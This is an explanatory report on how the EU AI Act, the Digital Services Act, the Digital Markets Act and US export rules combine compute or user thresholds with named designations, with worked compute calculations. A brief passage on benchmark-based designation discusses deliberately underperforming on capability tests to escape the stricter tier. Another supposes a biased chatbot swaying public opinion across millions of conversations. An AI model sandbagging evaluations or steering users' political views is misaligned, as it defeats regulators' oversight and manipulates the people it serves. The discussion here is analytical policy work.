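# Combining general thresholds with named designations in AI regulation

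## General criteria, named listings and the ways to combine them

A law that regulates only some AI models, online services or companies needs a way to select them. Legislators can set a general criterion, such as a number of users, and regulate everything that meets it. They can also have an authority draw up a list of names. Hybrid designation here means using a general criterion for part of the selection and named listings for the rest, as some laws do.

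Three of the main examples are European Union laws. The AI Act puts extra duties on the most capable general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with very large audiences. The Digital Markets Act regulates "gatekeepers", companies whose digital services many other businesses depend on to reach customers. The fourth example is a US rule of January 2025 on exporting the weights of frontier AI models. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run it. The US government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule is still worth studying because it combined a threshold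 for models with a list of countries.

Two authorities make most of the named designations. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, makes the decisions under all three EU laws, and its AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, decides which goods, software and technology need an export licence. It also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom exports need a licence. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) summarises the 2018 statute under which it keeps the list.

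### How a criterion errs and how a list errs

A general criterion is a rule that covers everything with a stated property, without naming anyone. A named listing is an official list or decision that identifies a particular model, service, company or country. An entry on a list often results from a designation, which is an authority's decision that a particular model or company belongs to the regulated class.

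Suppose a town wants owners to muzzle dangerous dogs in its park. It could require a muzzle on every dog over 25 kilograms. Anyone with a scale can apply that rule, and it covers a dog that arrived yesterday, even if town officials don't know the dog exists. But weight is only a proxy for danger, so the rule also applies to a harmless old Labrador and misses a vicious terrier that weighs less.

The town could instead keep a register of dogs that have bitten someone. This would settle most arguments in the park, since a dog is either on the register or it isn't. But a dog goes on the register only after somebody complains, an official investigates and the council decides. Dogs that bite are therefore listed late, and those whose victims don't complain are never listed.

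Neither fault comes from bad drafting. The town could lower the limit to 10 kilograms to cover the terrier, but the rule would then also require muzzles for many harmless spaniels. It could hire more inspectors to update the register more often, but some entries would still be out of date.

### Training compute

For AI models, the usual counterpart of the dog's weight is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, in the number format that computers use for fractions and very large numbers. FLOP is easily confused with FLOPS, or FLOP/s, which measures speed as the number of these operations per second.

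The AI Act's threshold for its stricter tier is 10^25 FLOP, and the American rule on model weights set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. A single chip sustaining 10^15 operations per second would need about 317 years to reach the European threshold. Ten thousand such chips would need just under twelve days to reach it and nearly four months to reach the American one.

Regulators like to use training compute as a measure because it is a single number that developers already have. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that training compute typically rises in proportion to the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model, chiefly its weights) multiplied by the number of training examples. Doubling both takes about four times the compute, so a single threshold can stand in for separate limits on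 model size and data. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which contained the model-weight rule, says that developers of advanced models fix a "compute budget" before training starts. Officials can therefore ask about compute before there is a finished model to test.

What counts toward the total is a legal choice. BIS included later training, such as fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model), but excluded data collection and curation. The AI Act refers to the cumulative amount of computation used for training.

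Compute is still a proxy, as both authorities acknowledge. BIS called it a reasonable one because performance tends to rise with compute when the model's architecture stays the same. But architectures and training methods change, and BIS observed in the same document that some developers' private algorithmic advances let them get more capability from the same computing resources. Two models trained with the same total compute can therefore differ considerably in capability.

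The European Commission's guidelines include examples of a general threshold covering models it should not and missing models it should. The Commission uses a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as an indication that a model is general-purpose, provided the model can also generate language, or images or video from text. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech meets this criterion because it produces text, but the Commission does not regard it as general-purpose because it can do only one narrow task. The same applies to a model that only sharpens images. In exceptional cases, a model below the threshold can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and it then counts as general-purpose.

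### Presumptions and the burden of proof

Lawmakers can soften a criterion by making it a presumption, a rule that treats one fact as established once another is shown, unless someone proves otherwise. Rebuttal is the evidence and argument offered to defeat the presumption.

Under a flat threshold, a company can contest only the measurement, but if the threshold creates a presumption, the company can also accept the measurement and contest what the law infers from it. For example, if a town presumes that heavy dogs are dangerous, the owner of a heavy Labrador can accept the reading on the scale and have a vet testify about the dog's teeth to show that it isn't dangerous.

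The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of compute has "high impact capabilities", the Act's test for its stricter tier. Models in that tier are "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", or systemic-risk models for short. The provider, the company that puts the model on the market, bears the burden of rebutting the presumption, as the law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025), its summary of the guidelines.

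The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor, as it often is for a new AI model. If nobody can show convincingly whether a model is dangerous, it stays in the regulated class when the provider carries the burden and outside it when the authority does. Much of a threshold's practical effect therefore depends on who carries the burden.

American export rules also use "presumption" in a second sense. When BIS reviews licence applications under a "presumption of denial", it expects to refuse them unless the applicant gives it reasons to decide otherwise. The phrase describes a policy for deciding applications, not a presumed fact about the model.

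### Four combinations

A criterion and a list can be joined in more than one order, and the order affects who bears the cost of a mistake.

A general threshold can trigger a decision that names a service. Under the Digital Services Act, a service meets the threshold for designation when it reaches 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The European Commission then names it, as it did with ChatGPT in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* (31 August 2026). The user count determines which services qualify, and the decision adds a fixed date and a public record of who is covered. This approach does little about harmful services that are small.

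The AI Act presumes that models above its compute threshold belong in the stricter tier, and the European Commission's *Article 51* lets the Commission place models below it there by decision if their capabilities or impact are equivalent. Providers can rebut the presumption for models the threshold wrongly includes, and the Commission can name those it wrongly leaves out. But a provider has to put together a case, and the Commission has to notice a model that no threshold has flagged.

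**A general control relaxed for named destinations or users.** The American model-weight rule required a licence to send closed (unpublished) weights above the compute threshold anywhere in the world, then lifted the requirement for certain recipients linked to 18 listed foreign destinations, subject to security conditions. Unlike a blacklist, this list benefits the countries on it, and a country left off remains under the full control even if it is trustworthy. The drafters could accept an incomplete list because the gaps burdened only the unlisted countries and the companies that wanted to export to them.

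A general rule can widen a list of names. The affiliates rule of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) automatically extends Entity List restrictions to any company that listed parties own by at least 50 percent (BIS, 2025). BIS first suspended the rule in 2025, and the suspension now runs until 10 January 2027. The rule covers new subsidiaries that officials have not yet heard of, but it gives exporters less certainty than a list of names alone, because they must also find out who owns each customer.

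### What gets named

The regimes also differ in what they name. The AI Act names models, the Digital Services Act names services, and the Digital Markets Act names companies for specified services. The Entity List names companies and other foreign parties, and the model-weight rule named countries and territories.

The kind of thing an authority names determines how long the name stays useful and how far it reaches. ChatGPT is a service, so OpenAI can replace the model inside it without affecting a designation based on the number of users. A list of models goes out of date faster, because a separately trained successor is a new model that someone has to classify. Naming a company can cover products that did not exist when the authority made its decision, and naming a country covers firms that the authority has never examined.

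Legal drafters sometimes mix these units. The model-weight rule listed destinations but also depended on where a recipient had its headquarters. Subject to the security conditions, a French company's data centre in Brazil could receive weights without a licence, but a Brazilian company's data centre in France could not, although France was on the list and Brazil was not.

### Whether the decision creates the duties

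A naming decision can create new duties, or it can confirm duties that the criterion has already imposed. Lawyers call the first kind constitutive and the second declaratory.

Designation under the Digital Services Act is constitutive, meaning that the extra duties depend on the designation itself. They apply from four months after the European Commission notifies the provider of its decision, according to the text of Article 33 reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. A service that passes 45 million users would therefore have no extra duties before then, even if the Commission took a year to act. The duties likewise last until the Commission revokes the designation, which it does once the service has stayed under the threshold for a full year.

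Under the AI Act, a model with high impact capabilities belongs in the stricter tier because of what it can do. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the condition being met or of learning that it will be met. The Commission also publishes a list of systemic-risk models, but the classification does not depend on that list. The Commission can also designate a model on grounds of equivalent capability or impact, and in that case its decision creates the duties. The Act therefore uses both routes, and a reader has to check which one applied to a given model.

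The affiliates rule goes further, because ownership alone would bring a subsidiary under the restrictions, even if BIS had made no decision about it or did not know it existed.

Whether the decision is constitutive or declaratory determines who bears the consequences of delay and error. If it is constitutive, a company can wait to be notified, and a slow or understaffed authority leaves it unregulated in the meantime. If it is declaratory, the company has to judge its own position, and if it judges wrongly, it may already be in breach before any official has looked at the case. For example, a search engine of any size has no additional duties under the Digital Services Act until the Commission designates it, but a model missing from the AI Act's list may still owe the stricter tier's duties.

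## The AI Act's compute presumption

The legal test for whether a provider's model belongs in the AI Act's stricter tier is based on capabilities rather than a numerical threshold. Under Article 51(1)(a), a general-purpose AI model is a systemic-risk model if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models".

This definition ranks models against each other. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission says it does not read the definition as a fixed level of capability and expects the required level to rise as models improve. The same model could therefore meet the definition one year and not the next.

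A provider would struggle to apply such a test alone, because it would need to know what its competitors' models can do. Article 51 calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", which the European Commission is supposed to specify through delegated acts, measures that change details of an EU law under a power granted by that law. Under the guidelines, which were written for the case where no such act exists, a provider has to notify the Commission only if its model crosses the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in Article 51(2) or if it has heavily modified a model that already had high-impact capabilities.

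The European Commission also says in its published Q&A on the Act that it does not expect providers of models below 10^25 FLOP to notify it or follow the stricter tier's rules, unless it has designated the model. For day-to-day purposes, the compute threshold has replaced the ranking, but the ranking matters again when a provider contests the presumption.

### The lower line at 10^23

Only general-purpose models can enter the stricter tier, so a provider first checks its model against the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Unlike the 10^25 threshold, this figure is not in the Act. The Commission derived it from a recital (an explanatory passage at the front of an EU law) that describes models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general-purpose.

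The consultation draft had set the threshold at 10^22, according to Orrick's comparison of the two versions. The European Commission says it dropped several reference models below 10^23 because academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research, and it judged them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

The remaining reference models show that compute tracks size only loosely. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. Its training used about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but exceeds the threshold, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

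The criterion also requires certain kinds of output, and the Commission singles out language among them because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. When the guidelines came out, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at the 10^23 level and another 126 that might be.

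The guidelines are not legally binding, but in practice they bind the Commission, which says it will base its enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's online edition of the Act, updated to July 2026, still refers readers to the guidelines.

### What counts towards 10^25

For the 10^23 threshold, the European Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it uses a broader measure, cumulative compute. As a general rule, providers should include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, and the Commission gives examples of what counts and what doesn't.

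| Computation | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training (the main training run on a large body of data) and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
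| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | No |
| Exploratory research, and synthetic-data experiments that fail | No |
| Training a "parent" model whose abilities the developer distils into this one | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models that score answers | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

If a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the computation for all 100, because it needed to generate them all to find those ten. Excluding evaluations from the count is sensible because a developer near the threshold could otherwise lower its total by testing less.

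The treatment of distillation is harder to defend if the aim is to measure capability. Distillation means training one model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another. A company could use 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a large model and then distil it into a small one for 3 × 10^24. The small model may have much of the large one's ability, but its own total is less than a third of the threshold. The company would have to count the computation used to generate private training data with the large model, but not the far greater amount used to train the large model itself. The Act leaves it to the Commission to designate such models individually.

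### Estimating the total

Providers can choose how to estimate their compute, as long as in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30 percent. They must also document their assumptions. The European Commission describes two common approaches.

The hardware approach starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L their running time in seconds, H their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that peak they achieve. One of the Commission's reference models, an image generator, took 200,000 chip-hours, or 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. With a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and 50 percent utilisation, that comes to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, very close to the general-purpose threshold.

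The architecture approach starts from the model. For large language models of the standard "dense" kind, which use all their parameters on every token, there is a convenient approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six arises because processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes roughly four more.

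Suppose a company trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

The model is under the threshold. The company then trains it further, spending another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which by the same formula corresponds to 2.5 trillion more tokens:

9 × 10^24 + 1.5 × 10^24 = 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP

Now the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. If the company had instead spent the same 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP on red-teaming and on training a reward model, its total would still be 9 × 10^24 and the presumption would not apply.

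With the permitted error of 30 percent, an estimate of 9 × 10^24 means the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, so the model might have been over the threshold before the extra training began. To address this, the Commission asks providers whose estimates fall below the threshold to keep monitoring their actual and expected compute throughout the model's life.

### When the provider must notify

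Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission "without delay", and within two weeks at most. Developers allocate chips for large training runs in advance, so the two weeks usually start before the model crosses the threshold, when the provider learns that it will.

The European Commission therefore expects providers to estimate cumulative compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the company in the example had planned both stages from the outset, it would have estimated 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, and the two-week notification deadline would have run from that estimate. It might have had to notify the Commission before training anything.

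If the company planned only the first stage, it had nothing to notify at the start. If its managers then approve the further training on 1 March, the company knows from that day that the model will cross the threshold, and it must notify by 15 March at the latest. It may have to notify sooner, since the Commission thinks a notification may be due once the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is likely to cross the threshold. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations per second, would finish the extra training in under two days. The model could therefore cross the threshold, and the stricter duties could apply, well before the notification deadline.

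Compute used after the model's release still counts toward the threshold. The European Commission treats everything that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so the total would cross the threshold even if the extra 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP came a year after launch, in an update sold under a new name. Models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Here the same reading can benefit providers, because the Commission accepts that this grace period may cover a new release built on an old pre-training run. Outsiders may be unable to tell which releases qualify, because this can depend on unpublished training details.

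In a short notification, the provider reports its compute estimate to two significant figures and explains how it arrived at the number, including any approximations. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the provider submits the notification through EU SEND, a confidential filing platform.

A provider that fails to notify the Commission breaches the Act. This carried little immediate risk in the first year, because the duties applied from 2 August 2025 but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), whichever is higher. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI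 Office's first requests for information*.

### The duties that follow

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models can be exempt from the documentation duties.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists four further duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against theft and attack. The open-source exemption does not apply to these models. Providers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, or by other means if they explain to the Commission why those are adequate.

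These duties fall on providers that place a model on the EU market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns against assuming that a company can avoid them by keeping its model in-house. The Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A laboratory that uses an unreleased model to run part of a commercial service could therefore be covered. Models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research are outside the Act.

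### When someone else modifies the model

Companies often train an existing model further. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes the provider of the modified model. The European Commission considers the company the provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rule of thumb is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

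The Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. Under a fixed limit, a company that made a modest change to a very large model could become its provider, while one that transformed a small model might not.

If modifiers cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, they use a third of the relevant threshold instead. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is an ordinary general-purpose one. For any original above its threshold, this substitute is lower than a third of the true figure, so modifiers who don't know the figure face a stricter test than those who do.

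A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified version also has high-impact capabilities, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full set of stricter duties. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently large enough for this and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

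Under the one-third rule, whether a developer has to notify a model above the 10^25 threshold can depend on who did the further training. Suppose an unrelated company further trains the model from the worked example, which took 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The company uses 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of the original compute, so by the rule of thumb it does not become a provider. Yet the total is now 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, and the original developer would have had to notify if it had done the same work. The same is true of any outside addition of more than 1 × 10^24 and up to 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Above that, the outside company becomes the provider and has to count the original compute too, which puts its model over the threshold.

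The gap may be narrower in practice. The one-third figure is only an indication, and the Commission could find that a smaller modification changed the model significantly. It could also designate the model. If the outsider worked on behalf of the original developer, the work counts as the developer's own.

### Contesting the presumption

A provider whose model meets the threshold can contest the presumption under Article 52(2). It has to show that, because of its specific characteristics, the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks.

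The more promising argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, meaning it does not match the most advanced models. The European Commission wants to see benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished. It also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that bears on capability, such as the model's architecture, training data and techniques, and the tools it will have.

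The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far its compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. At 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, the model in the example is only 5 percent over. If the leading models had used many times as much, its provider would have a reasonable case for rebutting the presumption. A developer that had used 2 × 10^26 FLOP would find it much harder, because the compute that triggered the presumption would also count against the rebuttal.

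A provider can also, in principle, concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. It is difficult to see what that reason would be. The European Commission gives no example of one that would succeed, and it rules out the most obvious one, that the provider's safety measures have dealt with the risk. In the Commission's view, a model with good safeguards still presents systemic risk, though at an acceptable level. The stricter tier exists to make providers take such measures and keep them up, so it seems right that having them in place does not exempt a provider.

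The provider bears the burden of proof throughout, and the standard is demanding. The Commission asks whether the provider's arguments are supported well enough to call the presumption "manifestly" into question. Under Article 52(3), the Commission must reject the arguments if they are not and the provider has not shown that the model is free of systemic risk.

Timing makes the presumption harder to rebut. Under Article 52(2), the provider submits its arguments with its notification, which may be due before training has begun, when it has only forecasts to offer. The Commission has eased this problem somewhat. It may consider evidence that the provider sends later, and its decision can set conditions for reconsidering the question.

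Before rejecting the provider's arguments, the Commission has to send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. The Commission must give reasons whether it accepts or rejects the arguments.

A provider that contests the classification must still meet the stricter duties while the Commission decides, including evaluating its model, managing the risks and reporting incidents. If the Commission rejects its arguments, the model is confirmed as a systemic-risk model, and the provider is answerable for the duties from the moment the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end only when it informs the provider. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, so the provider must keep meeting the duties however long it takes, and a developer that replaces its models every few months may see little point in contesting the classification.

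Even after the Commission's acceptance, the provider has to notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the provider learns that the information was seriously incomplete or wrong. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the same model later on other grounds.

The Commission's guidance does not mention any provider that has tried to rebut the presumption. This is only weak evidence that none has, because notifications are confidential and a model whose provider succeeded would be absent from the published list of systemic-risk models, just like a model that had never reached the threshold.

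## Designating an individual model under the AI Act

The compute presumption relies on providers to count the operations used in training and report the total. Where that isn't enough, Article 52 gives the European Commission two powers to name a model. The Act calls the result a designation in both cases, so the two powers are easy to confuse.

Article 52(1) covers providers that should have notified the Commission and didn't. Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and sells access to it in the EU without notifying the Commission. Under the Act, the model is presumed to belong in the stricter tier from the moment it crosses the threshold, and the provider is in breach once the notification deadline passes. If the Commission finds out, it can designate the model, which confirms duties the provider already has.

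Under Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4), the Commission can designate a model that never met the condition if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, whatever its training compute. The small distilled model from the earlier example is an obvious candidate. Its provider has no stricter duties until the Commission designates the model.

The European Commission must base a designation for equivalence on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, and the provider can later ask for a reassessment. Article 52, as the Commission publishes it, attaches neither safeguard to the designation of an unnotified model. A provider that never notified has also missed the usual opportunity for a rebuttal, though it could still comment before the decision under the general EU right to be heard.

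Article 52(1) refers to a model "presenting systemic risks" of which the Commission has not received notice. This is better read as covering only models that meet the compute threshold, because the sentence directly follows the duty to notify, which doesn't apply to models below the threshold. Article 52(1) doesn't mention compute, so it could be read as covering those models too, but that reading would let the Commission skip Annex XIII whenever it chose.

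### The seven criteria

Annex XIII contains seven criteria, lettered (a) to (g), which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces in full. The Commission must take them all into account, but they are unweighted and only one includes a number. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment".

Three of the criteria concern what went into the model. Criterion (a) is the number of parameters, and criterion (b) is the quality or size of the training data, measured for example in tokens. Criterion (c) is training compute again, but the Commission can infer it from the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of the training, which helps when a provider won't disclose its figures. If a chip sustains 5 × 10^14 operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent, then 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours and costs roughly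 $11 million. On the same assumptions, the Commission could infer about 7 × 10^24 FLOP from a credible report of an $8 million training run.

Criterion (d) covers the kinds of input and output a model handles, such as text to text or text to image. The Commission has to consider the state of the art for each kind, so a model could count as advanced in one medium without being especially large. The annex also singles out unusual data types, such as biological sequences. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, which excludes a model that only predicts protein structures, however dangerous its output might be.

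Criterion (e) covers benchmarks and other evaluations of what the model can do, including how many tasks it can perform without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use. The European Commission says in its FAQ that autonomy or tool use can be decisive in a designation. A model's tools depend partly on how it is deployed. The same weights can do much more once a provider connects them to a web browser and a machine for running code, so the case for designating a model may grow after its release without any retraining.

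Criterion (f) is whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach. The annex presumes this once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. A two-person design studio counts the same as a car manufacturer. Because the wording is "made available", a firm that signs up but never uses the model arguably counts too.

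This presumption has a much weaker legal effect than the one at 10^25 FLOP. A provider that gains its ten-thousandth business customer doesn't have to notify anyone and takes on no new duties. The presumption only means that the Commission doesn't have to prove one of seven points if it opens a case. Counting customers may also miss widely used models whose weights anyone can download, because their users often have no reason to register.

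Criterion (g), the number of registered end-users, has no figure attached.

### Whether reach is enough

It is unclear whether the Commission could designate a mediocre model only because it is very widely used. Article 51(1)(b) refers to equivalent capabilities "or" impact, and recital 111 also treats significant market impact through reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities.

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, argue that considering reach is legally feasible and worth doing. They are concerned about bias. A chatbot that tends to argue against AI regulation when asked about it would have little effect in one conversation, but could shift public opinion over millions of them. A model doesn't need to be at the frontier to have this effect. They accept that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe,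 but consider it almost certain that the lesser harms are already occurring.

The main objection is that Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which suggests that a model without such capabilities can't present one. The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the code of practice relied on this reading. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they said they had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to it.

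The definition is binding, unlike the recital, so a designation based on user numbers alone would be open to challenge. User numbers are more likely to decide the outcome for a model already close to the frontier.

### How the Commission might measure equivalence

The Act does not define "equivalent". In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's in-house science service, published six studies by outside experts that are relevant to this problem. The studies represent the experts' opinions and do not bind the Commission.

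Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, combine benchmark results into a single score. They use the results of more than 30 models on four tests: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GPQA-diamond (science questions that can take an expert over half an hour), MATH-level-5 (hard mathematics problems) and HumanEval (programming tasks). They rescale each test's scores to make them comparable, then apply principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most across the models. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so this combination is a rough measure of general capability.

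For their data, the result is:

Score = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30A + 1.98H − 5.25

M, G, A and H are a model's results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, as fractions between 0 and 1. The regulator then picks a reference model that it considers borderline, and that model's score becomes the threshold. The study uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example, which gives a threshold of 0.99.

Suppose the distilled model gets 70 percent on MMLU-Pro, 48 percent on GPQA-diamond, 55 percent on MATH-level-5 and 88 percent on HumanEval:

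1.82 + 1.57 + 1.27 + 1.74 − 5.25 = 1.15

The model is over the threshold, even though it used less than a third of the compute that triggers the presumption. If it had scored 42 percent on GPQA-diamond instead of 48, its overall score would be 0.95, just below the threshold.

To save money, the experts suggest testing in stages, with illustrative cut-offs at each of the first two. A model that scores below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. One that passes would take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with cut-offs of 40 and 45 percent. Only the remaining models would take the more expensive tests, which include software and machine-learning tasks.

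Any such formula quickly goes out of date. Hobbhahn and colleagues already suspected that HumanEval had stopped distinguishing between leading models by May 2025. They recommend revising the tests and the threshold every six months, and dropping a test once the three best models are within one percentage point of its ceiling. GPT-4o is now far behind the frontier, so keeping it as the reference would bring many models into the tier that are not among the most advanced. The choice of reference model largely determines which models are in the tier, and the experts leave that choice to the regulator.

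A provider might also deliberately make its model do badly in tests. The experts answer that low scores would put off customers, and that if the regulator gets much better results by the same method, its results should prevail. They concede that a provider can do this more easily in tests of autonomous work, where more depends on the software around the model. The Commission says that a model's ability to work autonomously can be decisive.

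A general score also gives little information about specific dangers. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend a further filter that would limit costly safety tests to models that reach a set level of capability or that providers intend for high-risk uses.

Röttger and colleagues would measure reach by counting the people who interact directly with a model, through an app or a programming interface, and would have providers above certain thresholds report monthly figures. This measures influence better than the annex's count of registered business users, because a company that builds a chatbot on another firm's model counts as one user even if a million people talk to the model through it.

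### Qualified alerts

The Commission can open a case on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission. They serve two-year terms and can't work for a model provider during that time.

The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51 for the stricter tier. The alert must give a point of contact for the provider, describe the relevant facts and explain the panel's reasons, along with any other information the panel considers relevant.

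These grounds don't fully match the powers to designate. Article 52(4) mentions only alerts about a concrete risk. An alert that a model meets the conditions of Article 51 fits Article 52(1) better, since it can make the Commission aware of a model whose provider has not notified it. The mismatch probably has little practical effect, because the Commission can also designate a model for equivalence without an alert.

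*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the alert procedure. An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 votes on a panel of 60. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 or close the alert. If the Office asks for more information, the alert is incomplete until the panel supplies it.

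If the AI Office decides to act, it must first inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which is made up of member state representatives. It can request documents, evaluate the model, or require the provider to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the market. The panel's secretariat then picks a rapporteur and two other members to advise on the case.

These measures do not include designation, which the Commission has to decide on separately under Article 52. An alert can produce the evidence for a designation, but closing the alert would not stop the Commission from designating the model later.

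The panel has limited means of gathering evidence. A third of its members (20 on a full panel) must authorise any request to the AI Office for information from a provider, and the Office can refuse the request as unnecessary or disproportionate. Members may prepare alerts on their own initiative, but the regulation provides payment only for tasks the AI Office has requested. An expert who suspects that a small model from a secretive developer is unusually capable may therefore have to prepare the case unpaid, from public information, and then persuade 30 colleagues.

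Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission would rely on alerts from the scientific panel to monitor models during the year before its enforcement powers began. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, so nobody could issue an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

### Asking for a reassessment

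A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Article 52(4) can ask it to reconsider from six months after the decision. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission reassesses the model and upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

The most common new reason should be progress in other models, since a model that matched the most advanced ones in March may be well behind them by September, even if it has not changed. If the Commission designated a model partly for its reach, a collapse in user numbers might also count. An argument that the decision was wrong from the start is not a new reason, and a provider that wants to make that argument has to go to the EU courts.

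Under Article 52, the Commission must take a provider's request for reassessment into account, but it "may" decide to reassess, so the provider has no right to a reassessment. The article also sets no deadline for an answer. The provider must keep meeting the stricter duties until the Commission chooses to end the designation, even if the model would no longer qualify.

### The list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets and other confidential information. The duty covers every such model, whether it qualifies through its capabilities or by designation.

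By early December 2026, there was no public sign of such a list on the European Commission's pages about the Act, or of any designation under either power. Its page on Article 52, which shows the text as it stood in late July, links to the guidelines but not to a list.

The Commission has not announced a qualified alert either. *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, its report on the scientific panel's 23 November meeting, mentions none and describes the panel as still "scoping" its first work on subjects such as cyber risk and loss of control.

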